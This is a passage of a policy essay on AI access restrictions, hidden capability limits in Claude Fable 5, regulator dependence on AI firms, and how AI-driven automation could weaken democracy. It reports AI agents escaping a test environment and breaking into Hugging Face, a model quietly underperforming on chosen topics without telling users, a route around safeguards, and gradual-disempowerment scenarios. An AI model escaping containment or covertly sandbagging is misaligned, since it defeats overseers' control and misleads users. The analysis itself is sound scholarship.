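The case for limiting such a model is strong. A company that finds a flaw in its software must write a correction, test it and get millions of customers to install it, while an attacker can use the flaw as soon as he finds it. If Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone on the same day, attackers could have searched for the same flaws as defenders and exploited many of them before they were fixed. Giving defenders the model first lets them fix some flaws before attackers find them. Anthropic could also restore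 access to a customer it had wrongly refused, but it can't undo harm already done.

Later events support this reasoning. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) reported that the company's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that checking and correcting flaws had become slower than finding them. The company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project. It also admitted that it had not yet developed safeguards that could separate attackers from defenders well enough for a general release of these abilities, and that it knew of no other developer that had.

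Some people doubted Anthropic's motives. *The Batch*, a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, compared the launch with OpenAI's decision in 2019 to publicise the dangers of GPT-2 while holding it back (*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*). GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless. Mythos differs because software makers outside Anthropic confirmed and corrected many of the flaws it found. The danger is real even if the publicity also helped Anthropic's sales.

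A harder problem is deciding who should choose the defenders. JPMorganChase, an American bank, was the only bank among the named partners. Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, said that all relevant institutions should have the model "to avoid competitive distortions", according to Bloomberg Government's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026). By early May no European government had access either, and the euro area's finance ministers discussed the matter in Brussels. But not all European supervisors wanted immediate, broad access. Switzerland's financial regulator, FINMA, warned that it could endanger Swiss banks by giving them more reports of flaws than their security teams could handle.

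The White House also influenced who could use Anthropic's Mythos. In the spring it refused Anthropic's proposal to admit about 70 more organisations. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reports that officials thought Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors. They also worried about misuse. Anthropic replied that "Compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). The US National Security Agency was already using Mythos at the time.

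European banks could lobby Anthropic and Washington, but neither owed them a hearing. Companies are mostly free to choose their customers, with exceptions such as discrimination law and some duties that competition law puts on dominant firms. Anthropic has announced that new partners must meet its security requirements, but it has not announced any independent review for organisations it turns away. Such a review would have given those organisations reasons they could respond to, though it might not have widened access, since the one elected government that intervened wanted fewer users than Anthropic did.

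### GPT-6 Astra's limited abilities

OpenAI faced a similar choice in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra. It had a written standard to apply, its own Preparedness Framework. Under the framework, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit zero-day flaws of all severities in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra met this standard. On 1 September it declared Astra its first Critical model, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

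OpenAI sold Astra to the public but at first gave only a group of testers access to its advanced cybersecurity abilities. It planned to extend access next to members of Daybreak Blue, part of its programme for security professionals. Blue members get general-purpose models suited to defensive work. Members of a second tier, Daybreak Red, get specialised models that refuse fewer dangerous requests, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*.

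OpenAI had reason to worry about the model itself as well as its users, because a capable model that misunderstands its limits can do damage even if every customer is honest. In July, OpenAI agents running on other models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and OpenAI took days to notice.

But OpenAI also profits from controlling access. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI regards defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue and a priority for its new sales chief. So OpenAI both judges how dangerous the ability is and charges for access to it. This doesn't show that OpenAI misjudged Astra, but a customer who suspects a commercial motive has to trust OpenAI's explanation.

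Some security researchers say OpenAI's limits on Daybreak Blue are too strict and leave defenders worse off than attackers, who can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). OpenAI has responded by making better tools for the people it admits. On 5 November it launched *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a model that it says does better than Astra on most security tasks, and offered it first to a limited number of Red customers. OpenAI also used the model to find flaws in free software and prepared corrections for 948 possible problems in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. The search cost $1.2 million. The work benefits everyone who uses Linux, including people OpenAI would never admit to Daybreak, but OpenAI chose which software to search.

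### The hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class model for the general public. Fable passed certain requests for help with cybersecurity or biology to a weaker model and notified the customer. But it would answer requests for help with building frontier AI models less well than it could, without notifying the customer.

Anthropic disclosed this in one paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, a document about its abilities and safety testing. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the passage. The practice covered work such as building the systems that train large models and designing AI chips. Anthropic's reason was that recent models could speed up the development of their successors. It wanted to avoid helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms", where "these terms"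 refers to its ban on using Claude to develop competing models.

This reason mixes safety with commercial interest more than the reason for restricting Mythos did. A company might sensibly refuse to help a rival it considers reckless train a dangerous model, but a company that only wanted to stay ahead would impose the same limit. Hiding the limit can also serve safety, because a customer who sees a refusal can try other wordings until one works. But a researcher who received a deliberately poor answer might waste weeks on it, or publish a false conclusion about what the model could do.

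Critics of the policy included people who usually side with Anthropic on safety. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, calling it "anti-science". Jeremy Howard, who runs the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for frontier research while weakening it for everyone else. Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, said the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly.

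Anthropic apologised within about a day and promised to make the limits visible, but not to remove them. Konwinski was referring to this episode when he wrote that Anthropic had "assumed the decision was theirs to make". Anthropic had estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of the traffic to Fable, but AI researchers outside the companies were likely to be among the customers affected.

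The quick reversal shows that public criticism can work as a kind of appeal. It worked here because Anthropic had disclosed the policy, though inconspicuously, and because the people who noticed had large audiences. A doctoral student who found that Fable was oddly bad at her subject would have had no disclosed policy to point to and no large audience. Konwinski's objection still applies after the apology, because the company that made the rule still judges complaints about it. The objection is weaker against the limit itself, since software companies often forbid customers to use a product to build a competing one, and few people think a democracy should vote on each of those contracts. It becomes stronger as the product becomes essential to researchers.

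### Who gets the credit for discoveries

On 6 October 2026, in a post called *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not released. The same model was behind OpenAI's claim a month earlier about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. One new result concerns the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof could contain errors.

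Many of the manuscripts include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Anyone with a suitable computer can run that check, so mathematicians don't have to trust OpenAI that the steps are valid. They still have to confirm that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims, because a correct proof of the wrong statement is easy to produce. Checking the rest by hand is slow. A referee who spent two weeks on each of the 722 manuscripts would need nearly 28 years.

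Mathematicians now have the results without the means of producing them. They can't ask the model why it tried one approach first, point it at their own problems, or count how often it failed. The failure rate matters because a model that solves one problem in three is a very different tool from one that solves one in a thousand. OpenAI also chose the problems, or at least which results to publish. The theorems are no less valuable for this, because mathematicians can build on a proof regardless of how it was found. OpenAI could also have kept all 722 to itself.

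A dispute over an enzyme system shows another side of this dependence. In September, Reuters reported Anthropic's claim that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The *New York Times* then reported that a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Both accounts could be true if Claude contributed an important step to work the group had nearly finished. In that case, the discovery would be better evidence that Claude can assist scientists than that it can make discoveries on its own.

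Scientists win grants and jobs by getting credit for their work, and a company with a large press office can reach far more people with its version of events than a university laboratory can. Scientists also enter unpublished ideas into the AI models they use. When Anthropic launched Fable, it adopted a rule of keeping customers' data for 30 days so that it could detect misuse. This is a reasonable precaution, but it leaves a record of unpublished research with a company that does its own research. A scientist who objects can use a different model, or run an open-weight one on her university's computers.

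### Judging a company with its own help

Regulators rely on AI companies for some of the expertise they need to judge those same companies. After Anthropic's Mythos model appeared, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the largest economies, had to consider how a model it did not have might threaten banks. It reportedly arranged for Anthropic to explain the danger to the board's chair, Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England (Payment Expert, *Anthropic briefs FSB as European banks remain locked out*, 2026). Asking Anthropic made sense because it knew the model best, but a regulator that can't run its own tests must rely on what the company chooses to test and report.

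In late May, Anthropic proposed giving Mythos to ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, and Anthropic and the EU then spent months arguing about how much access ENISA would get. By 10 September ENISA was testing Mythos 5, but it would not get the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). Britain's government AI institute, which had been among the first outside the United States to test the original Mythos, reportedly did not get 5.1 either. Inspectors can still learn a lot from testing an older model, but the company will have sold or used the new one before their report comes out.

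On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's release, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could comply only by switching off both models for everyone. The government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, and that the examples it had seen exposed minor flaws other public models could find. A guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), described the order as an escalation in American export controls on AI.

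Anthropic was now in the position of the banks it had left out of Glasswing. The government had cut off its access to customers without giving detailed reasons, and Anthropic asked for a transparent and fair process set out in law. The government later eased the restrictions. The order shows that a state can overrule a frontier developer within hours, which counts against any claim that these companies already govern themselves. But the public could not tell who was right, because Anthropic had published its side, the government had not published evidence, and no independent body with its own staff and access to the model had published a finding.

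Industry's share of the witnesses at congressional hearings on AI has tripled since 2017, while academics have become much rarer, according to SiliconANGLE's (2026) report on the Stanford index. Company witnesses may be honest and well informed, but they rarely volunteer the best argument for regulating their employer. Sharma and Monalisa, two researchers writing in the *Indian Express*, argue that the public should not have to wait for employees to resign before it learns about dangers inside the companies.

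The dependence could grow if officials use AI for their evaluations. An understaffed agency might ask Claude to read Anthropic's next 319-page system card and list its weaknesses. Claude might do this well, and there is no sign that Anthropic has ever weakened Claude's answers to a regulator. But the Fable episode showed that a developer can weaken answers on a chosen subject without telling the user. The agency's best protection is to ask a rival's model and an open-weight model the same question, then have a person compare the answers. This works as long as the agency still employs people who can tell a good answer from a bad one.

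Governments can reduce their dependence by demanding access by law. A European Commission spokesman said that the EU's AI Office would ensure access to Mythos if needed once it gained enforcement powers in August 2026, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. ENISA got access a month after that date, although the Commission credited constructive talks with Anthropic. Governments can also use competition between companies. OpenAI gave the Commission access to one of its new models while Anthropic was still withholding access. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, also wants Europe to build its own AI and rely less on single companies, PYMNTS's *EU and White House Met on Anthropic Access Following Ban* reports. That would be the most expensive option, and European regulators would face the same dependence on European developers with a leading model.

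### Evidence that expertise is spreading

Much of the knowledge behind AI is public. Stanford HAI counts 5.6 million open-source AI projects on GitHub, where programmers share code, and finds that uploads to Hugging Face have tripled since 2023. Its best example of what outsiders can do with public methods is Olmo 3.1 Think, a model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, which selected its training data carefully. The model has 32 billion parameters, roughly a ninetieth as many as Grok 4, but Stanford HAI describes the two models' results on several tests as comparable. However, a chart in the same chapter shows that an Olmo 3 model scored 78% on a mathematics competition for high-school students, while Grok 4 scored 93%.

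Outsiders can also do things with open-weight models that they can't do with closed ones. A university that studies how models work may prefer an older model whose internals it can examine to a newer one it can only query. The lag of about four months matters much more to a bank if its attackers have the newest model. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards. If that prediction holds, a few companies will be able to choose which defenders get such models for only a short time, and Glasswing's partners will have had good reason to hurry.

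So far the restrictions have not lasted long. Anthropic put a safeguarded Mythos-class model on general sale nine weeks after it announced Mythos Preview. In April it charged $125 per million output tokens for Mythos, and by November its best publicly available model cost $40. Companies that control access to expertise also want to sell it, which pushes them to widen access faster than a cautious regulator might.

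People who could never afford experts have probably gained the most from chatbots. A tenant who gets an eviction notice can ask a free chatbot what it means, when she must reply and whether the landlord has followed the rules. Otherwise she might have paid a lawyer hundreds of dollars or, more likely, gone without advice. The chatbot will sometimes be wrong, but she can ask a second company's chatbot and bring the answers and better questions to a legal aid office. This makes her less dependent on her landlord's lawyer. But she has no say in what a company lets its chatbot discuss or whether it keeps the chatbot free.

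Konwinski's research commons would help researchers more than tenants. Governments, philanthropists and companies would pay for its computing, and scientists could work on leading models without joining a private laboratory. He thinks safety improves when more people can find mistakes, as it did in medicine and aviation, and he points out that the internet's builders kept its basic protocols open when large telecommunications companies would have preferred to own them. He concedes that a commons would not match the budgets of the largest companies. If its scientists trained a model that could break into banks, they would also face those companies' hardest decision, which is who may use such a model, and they would need rules for refusing people and hearing their complaints.

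## What citizens lose if the economy no longer needs their work

Citizens who depend on an AI company for advice still have leverage over powerful people who need their work, taxes or military service. They rarely have to threaten to withhold these, because a government that wants productive workers has its own reasons to build schools and hospitals. If AI did most of the work, the government would have less reason to build them, and citizens' threats would be less effective.

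### What people can withhold

In May 1902, about 147,000 miners in Pennsylvania stopped digging the hard coal that heated homes across the eastern United States. By October the cities were short of fuel, and President Theodore Roosevelt pressed the mine owners to accept arbitration. The miners won a 10% raise and a shorter working day. *Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026) contrasts the American government's willingness to compensate miners in 1902 and 1943 with the Mexican state's repression of miners who feared that machines would replace them. Strikes give workers leverage, but the state can still respond with force.

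A strike hurts an employer by stopping work that the employer needs. Suppose 100 invoice clerks, who together process 6,000 invoices an hour for $3,600 in wages, go on strike. Without AI, the invoices pile up. If AI can process them for 12 cents each, the employer spends $720 an hour instead of $3,600 and saves money during the strike. Even if the AI does the work less well than the clerks, it only has to be good enough until they give up, so workers could lose leverage well before they lose their jobs.

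Workers who are hard to replace can still win concessions. American film and television writers struck for 148 days in 2023 and secured limits on how studios could use AI, at a time when the studios couldn't do without them. Some workers might even gain leverage. If every office in a city ran on AI, the electricians who kept the data centres going could demand a great deal, but they would be bargaining only for themselves. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) warns that AI companies could also disrupt a whole country, as a national strike does, by cutting off critical applications.

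Taxes on wages also give people leverage, though less visibly. Payroll taxes supply about a third of the US federal government's revenue, and individual income taxes, which people pay largely out of wages, supply about half. Medieval English kings who wanted money for a war had to call a parliament, and parliaments asked for something in return. A modern employee can't refuse in the same way, because her employer sends the tax to the government before paying her. But she still has some leverage, because the government collects more tax when she has a well-paid job. If AI companies paid most of the taxes, officials would have reason to worry more about those companies and less about her.

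Governments that needed mass armies often made concessions to the people they conscripted. Britain gave the vote to nearly all men and to many women in 1918. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting young men to fight in Vietnam. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage argue in *Taxing the Rich* (2016) that governments taxed the rich most heavily when mass conscription made it seem unfair for the wealthy to profit while others fought.

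Carvalho expects AI and robots to break the link between a country's military power and the size of its population. That link has already weakened without ending democracy, since the United States stopped drafting soldiers in 1973 and still holds elections. But population still matters. Drones do much of the killing in Ukraine, yet in 2024 its government lowered the minimum conscription age from 27 to 25 because it was short of soldiers.

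Officials can refuse orders, which may matter most when a government is prepared to break the law. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government. Police and soldiers stood ready, but nobody gave the order to shoot, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. This check often fails. In May of the same year, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing, but the Chinese government jailed him and found other commanders who obeyed.

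In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that today's autocrats can only be as repressive as the people who carry out their orders will tolerate. He thinks AI could remove that limit by letting a handful of people operate an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. A developer could train an AI system to refuse some orders, as General Xu did, but the developer would then decide which orders to refuse, a decision that thousands of soldiers used to make individually.

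### Four accounts of the danger

Economists and AI researchers have described several ways ordinary people could lose influence, and they disagree about how much AI would have to do first. Bell and Korinek (2023), in *AI's Economic Peril*, describe a loop that could start while most people still had jobs. If AI makes a few people much richer and lowers many people's wages, the rich can buy more influence over government, and those who lost out become angrier and more open to populists. Both weaken democracy, and the government then does less to tax the rich or protect workers, so inequality grows and the loop repeats. Bell and Korinek think a sudden shock, such as mass layoffs, could speed it up until society settled into great inequality with little voice for ordinary citizens.

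There is less evidence for the second half of the loop than for the first. Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues explain in *Democracy, Redistribution, and Inequality* that democracy can fail to reduce inequality if the rich capture it or if it mainly serves the middle class. They found that democracies collect more tax, but found no reliable effect on inequality. Damage to democracy may therefore increase inequality less than the loop implies.

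The first half doesn't require AI to make anybody useless. In a book published in August 2026, Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel prize, argues that liberal democracy was popular because it delivered shared prosperity, good public services and a real say in public affairs. Employers still needed most people without college degrees, but according to a summary on the IWB Blog, he thinks liberal democracy lost support as automation and trade took good jobs from them.

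Amodei goes further, arguing that democracy ultimately rests on the economy's need for the whole population. If people lose that economic leverage, he writes, the implicit social contract may stop working. He compares today's fortunes with that of John D. Rockefeller, who at his peak owned about 2% of a year's American output. The same share would now be about $600 billion, and Elon Musk already had about $700 billion when Amodei wrote. The danger Amodei describes here is that a few rich people will control policy because nobody else has anything to bargain with. He treats the danger that a government will use AI to crush its citizens separately, ranking the Chinese Communist Party as the most serious threat of that kind and AI companies as the fourth. As an AI executive, he has an interest in that ranking, though he also says the companies deserve close scrutiny.

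*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that powerful people could lose their reason to invest in everyone else, even without a tyrant or a conspiracy. A government that earns its money from AI gains little by teaching a child to read, and a company that runs on AI gains little by training a graduate. Drago and Laine expect companies to freeze entry-level hiring first, then lay off staff in waves, starting with junior employees and moving up. They compare the result to countries that live on oil and neglect their people, and they want to spread powerful AI widely so that ordinary people remain productive.

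Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, doubt that even the owners would stay in charge. In their view, economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they can't function without human workers, officials and audiences. A company's directors might accept an AI system's advice because their competitors do, until after ten years no director understands the business well enough to reject it. The shareholders would still own the company, but nobody would really be running it for them. The same could happen in a ministry. No AI system would need a secret plan to take over, because each step would look like an ordinary improvement in efficiency.

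These writers would respond differently to a country where AI does most of the work and the government pays every citizen a generous income. Bell and Korinek would find much of what they want, since incomes would be fairly equal. Amodei would ask who controlled the drones. Drago and Laine would ask why the government should keep paying people it didn't need, and Kulveit and his colleagues would doubt that the ministers were still making the decisions. Bell and Korinek's account has the most historical evidence. The other three predict what would happen in a society that doesn't need most people's work, and no such society has existed.

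### When the powerful make concessions

In the nineteenth century the elites of most Western countries gave the vote to people who then taxed them. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) explains this as a way of avoiding revolution. The lectures *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence* (Acemoglu, 2026) derive the condition under which a threat of revolution matters.

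A rich minority receives a share θ of national income and everyone else shares the remaining 1 − θ. A revolt always succeeds, but it destroys a share μ of the economy forever. The rebels then divide what is left, 1 − μ, among themselves. They gain if 1 − μ is larger than 1 − θ, which is the same as:

θ > μ

Revolt is attractive when the elite's share of income is greater than the share that revolt would destroy. Suppose the richest tenth of the population receives $55 of every $100 and the other nine tenths share $45. If a revolt destroyed half the economy, those nine tenths would gain by sharing the remaining $50. If it destroyed 60%, they would be left with $40 and would lose by revolting, so the elite could ignore them.

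When revolt is attractive, the elite can try to buy peace. Suppose it agrees to a 50% tax on all income, of which $12.50 of every $100 of income is lost to the waste that taxes cause, and the rest of the revenue is paid out equally. The nine tenths would end up with $56.25, more than the $50 they would have after a revolt. But the rich have no reason to keep paying once the danger has passed, which happens quickly because people can organise a revolt only occasionally. *A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2001) gives recessions as an example of a time when revolt is a threat, since people then have less to lose.

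If citizens expect to be able to threaten a revolt in only one year out of ten, they should expect the tax in only one year out of ten. If they value next year's income at 90% of this year's, the elite's promise is worth about $47 a year on average. That is less than the $50 they would get by revolting, so they revolt. The elite can prevent this by granting the vote, which citizens would keep after the threat of revolt had passed. Citizens could then choose the tax every year and receive the full $56.25.

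AI would affect both sides of the condition. If the owners of AI received $80 of every $100, everyone else would share $20, and a revolt that left them $50 to share would be far more tempting. But AI could also make revolt more destructive or easier to defeat. If fighting automated police and weapons would destroy 90% of the economy, the rebels would share only $10. They would be better off with their $20, so the elite could keep its $80 without conceding anything. The outcome therefore depends on whether inequality or the losses from revolt grow faster.

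However, automation might also make a revolt less destructive. A factory that needs its workers may stand idle for months after a revolution, but rebels who captured a working data centre might keep it running. Its owners could prevent this if they could disable the machines remotely.

AI surveillance would also give people fewer chances to organise. In Acemoglu's model, fewer chances make temporary promises less credible, so the elite has more need to offer something lasting, such as the vote. But if surveillance removed those chances altogether, the elite would have nothing to fear and no reason to offer anything.

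Apolte (2010), in *Why is there no Revolution in North‐Korea?*, objects that the condition describes a group's interest, while individuals decide whether to revolt. A North Korean might be much better off after a revolution, but she would be better off still if other people took the risk. A strong shared motive may therefore produce no revolt. With AI, people also can't yet tell which of them share the motive. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026), a preprint, reports that forecasts of which jobs are vulnerable differ widely, and that many people fear for their jobs while a majority remains optimistic about AI overall.

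*Automation and Repression* deals with part of Apolte's objection. In its model, each worker guesses how many others will join a revolt and stays at home if she expects too few. The government's chance of survival equals what a worker loses by rebelling (her wage and any other losses) divided by the reward for joining a successful revolt, which grows with capital income. If the reward is worth twice the capital income per worker and rebels lose only their wages, the government has a 75% chance of surviving when workers receive 60% of national income and about a 21% chance when they receive 30%. But the model assumes that rebels get a satisfaction from success that people who stayed at home don't get, and without that assumption Apolte's problem returns.

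In the model, a government that serves only the owners of capital would limit automation if it could neither pay workers off nor repress them. It would choose the level of automation that gives workers the highest total wages, because that best protects the owners. Rulers have done something like this. The Roman emperor Vespasian is said to have rewarded an engineer who offered to move heavy columns cheaply, but to have declined to use the invention because he had to feed the poor.

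The government in the model usually prefers force to paying workers transfers. An army costs about the same fraction of output whether wages are high or low, while the cost of keeping workers content rises as automation reduces their share of income. Suppose force costs 15% of national income. If workers earn 60% of that income, a transfer of 5% might keep them content, and the government would pay it. If they earn 10%, it might take 40%, and the government would use force instead. Acemoglu and colleagues find that as capital accumulates, the economy tends towards repression unless force is very expensive or the threat of revolt is very weak. In an extension that begins with a democracy, the owners of capital come to support a coup.

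This is a warning about incentives, not a forecast. In the model, the owners are a single group with a government at its service, whereas real owners compete with each other and real governments answer to voters. The model may be too optimistic in taking the cost of repression as given. If Amodei is right that AI could replace the people who carry out orders, repression would become cheaper while workers lost income.

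### Countries that live on oil

Some governments already get most of their money without needing their citizens to work. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross tested whether this harms democracy, using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He found that countries which depended more on oil exports were less democratic, after allowing for income and for the large number of oil producers in the Middle East. He also found some support for three explanations. Oil governments tax little and spend generously, so people make fewer demands on them. They can afford large security forces. And oil wealth doesn't draw people into the factory and office jobs where they learn skills and organise.

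That last explanation comes closest to the argument about AI, because oil, like AI, can produce great wealth with few workers. But countries differ in many ways that Ross could not measure. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), compared countries with their own past, using data going back to 1800 for some. They found no general tendency for countries to become less democratic as they relied more on oil or minerals. Perhaps many oil states were autocracies before they produced oil and would have remained so without it.

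Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that oil's effect depends on the period. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil. Governments then took control of their oil industries, and after that, Andersen and Ross found, oil did make autocracies less likely to become democracies. Their reading seems better to me, since it explains why the older data show so little. It also complicates the comparison with AI, because the developers are now in the position of the foreign oil companies. A government becomes like an oil state only when it begins to rely on AI revenue, for example through taxes.

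Norway is the usual counterexample. It had been a democracy for generations when companies found large amounts of oil there in 1969. Its government taxes oil profits at 78% and puts the proceeds into a fund worth about $2 trillion, from which it normally spends only the expected return, about 3% a year. That pays for roughly a fifth to a quarter of the government's budget. Norwegians pay most of the rest through high taxes on wages and spending, and most adults have jobs. Norway shows that an established democracy can receive enormous wealth without losing its institutions, but not what would happen if the government no longer needed its citizens to work or pay tax.

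Kuwait is closer to that situation, because its citizens pay no income tax, the government employs most of those who work, and foreigners do most other jobs. Oil money does not always rule out representation, since Kuwait had an elected parliament for most of the period after 1963, with more power than others in the Gulf. In May 2024 the emir dissolved the parliament and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years, while Kuwaitis kept their salaries.

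Rulers who don't need their citizens' work may still need them to stay calm. When protests spread across the Arab world in 2011, Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, jobs and benefits for its citizens. In March it also sent troops to Bahrain, whose government was suppressing protests. Acemoglu's condition describes this behaviour well. The Saudi royal family offered its citizens money while it feared unrest, but it did not offer them a national vote.

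### Votes, courts and pensioners

Much of this argument depends on the idea that people get their way by threatening to withhold something. Critics can answer that democracies no longer work like that, because a vote counts the same whether or not the voter has a job, and a judge doesn't ask what a plaintiff contributes to the economy.

Pensioners are the best evidence for this reply. Most of them don't work, pay wage taxes or serve in the army, yet politicians are afraid of them. About three quarters of Americans aged 65 and over voted in 2024, compared with about half of those under 25. In July 2024 Britain's new government took a winter heating payment away from about 10 million pensioners. It restored the payment to most of them less than a year later, after an outcry and bad local election results, even though they had no work to withhold.

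Rich democracies have also proved very durable. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi reported in *Modernization* (1997) that no democracy had ever collapsed with an income per person above Argentina's in 1975. If AI makes democracies richer, it should also make them safer, but the finding may not apply to a country whose wealth comes from a few companies' data centres, because people in the rich democracies they studied had become rich largely through their own work and their incomes were spread widely.

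Pensioners can keep their rights without working because they live among people who work. Workers fund pensions, expect to claim their own one day, and have parents they would otherwise need to support. The police and judges who protect pensioners' rights are also workers, who can refuse to do their jobs. If nearly everyone lived as pensioners do, hardly anyone would have that power to defend them.

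Citizens' power to withhold their work matters when someone ignores the rules. In March 1920 soldiers seized Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp the head of the German government. The elected government fled and called for a general strike. Millions of workers stopped work, many civil servants refused to follow Kapp's instructions, and officials at the central bank wouldn't give him money. He gave up after four days. The elected government had the law on its side throughout, but it returned to power because strikers and officials refused to cooperate with Kapp.

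Most democracies never need rescuing, because politicians who lose elections leave office. They may leave because they believe in the rules or because they know what would happen if they stayed, and it's hard to tell from outside which reason matters more. If it's mostly belief, democracy could last long after the economy stops needing its citizens' work. I think both matter, so losing the leverage that work gives citizens would make a democracy more fragile without causing it to fail at any particular time. Citizens would still have time to act, since they can vote now and employers still need nearly all of them.

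### Whether money would restore leverage

The obvious remedy for lost wages is to tax the people who gained and pay the people who lost. Amodei favours progressive taxation, possibly aimed specifically at AI companies, and warns billionaires that if they don't support a good version they will get "a bad version designed by a mob". That warning works only while ordinary people have leverage, which he fears they will lose. Carvalho is more pessimistic and concludes that once elites no longer depend on anyone else, they will have no incentive to support a universal basic income, a regular unconditional payment to everyone.

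A basic income would also be expensive. Sperling, in *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age*, estimates that former presidential candidate Andrew Yang's plan would cost more than $3 trillion a year and Sam Altman's more recent proposal about $3.6 trillion. At their pace in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined revenue would pay for about eleven days of Altman's plan. The tax would therefore have to fall on a much larger part of the economy, at least for now.

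A basic income would give people some power over others, because people with a secure income can afford to attend meetings, hire a lawyer or leave a bad employer. It would also slow Bell and Korinek's loop by reducing inequality. But recipients would have nothing to withhold from the government if it cut the payments. Acemoglu and Robinson describe the same problem in nineteenth-century politics, when a transfer one year did not guarantee one the next.

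Alaska has tested this on a small scale. Since 1982 it has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016, when oil prices had fallen, Governor Bill Walker cut the dividend to $1,022, about half of what the usual formula would have given. The state's supreme court upheld the cut. Voters objected, and Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 on a promise of much larger payments. The legislature still decides the amount each year, and in 2025 it was $1,000. Alaskans used their votes to defend the dividend, with mixed results, and receiving it gave them no extra means of defending it.

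A public wealth fund could hold shares in AI companies, which would give the public a share of the profits and, because shares usually carry votes, some control over the companies. Norway's fund already owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares and votes at thousands of shareholder meetings. But the fund's managers would cast the votes under rules set by the government, so citizens would depend on the government they were trying to influence. If citizens held and voted their own shares, each would have a little power that the government didn't control. But many would probably sell their shares when they needed money, unless the law stopped them. A founder with special voting shares could also still outvote everyone else.

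In a 2026 essay, Bill Gates proposed a tax on the use and purchase of AI and robots. He also wants to reserve some kinds of jobs for people and create new institutions to manage the transition, according to GeekWire. Unlike a basic income, the tax would affect how many people employers need. A tax of 12 cents an invoice would double the ceiling on the clerk's wage, from $7.20 to $14.40 an hour. To protect her whole $36 wage, the tax would have to be 48 cents an invoice, four times the price of the service.

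A tax that high would give up much of the benefit of AI, and foreign firms could offer the same service untaxed. A lower tax would slow the replacement of workers and raise money, so it might be worthwhile. But it would also make the government more dependent on the companies it taxed. A finance ministry that got a third of its revenue from AI would be reluctant to approve a safety rule that cut AI sales, much as an oil state is reluctant to close a well.

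Jobs reserved for people would preserve more of citizens' leverage than payments would, if the work was needed. Sperling, who directed the National Economic Council under Presidents Clinton and Obama, opposes a basic income and wants to spend the gains from AI on "double dignity jobs", such as caring for disabled people, teaching young children and counselling students. He calculates that the United States could support 20 million of these jobs at $75,000 each, add child allowances, wage bonuses and help with retraining, and still spend about $1 trillion a year less than a basic income would cost. If home carers went on strike, old people would be left without help, so the government would have to listen to them. A clerk whose job existed only because the law banned automating it would have much less leverage, since the government could end a strike by lifting the ban.

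Other proposals would give people power directly. In *AI's economic peril to democracy* (2024), Bell and Korinek recommend stronger unions, a say for workers in how companies use technology, public funding of election campaigns, and budgets that citizens help to allocate. Waiting to see how many jobs AI takes would make strong unions harder to build, since employers might by then have less need for their members.

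Amodei's proposed limits on government would protect people from force. He wants to ban the use of AI for mass surveillance and propaganda at home, and he suggests that branches of government other than the executive might help oversee autonomous weapons. If the law required many officers to approve the use of armed drones against a crowd, each could still refuse. The same requirement could slow a democratic army fighting an enemy whose drones needed no approval. Amodei doesn't propose an outright ban on autonomous weapons, because he thinks democracies may need them to defend themselves.

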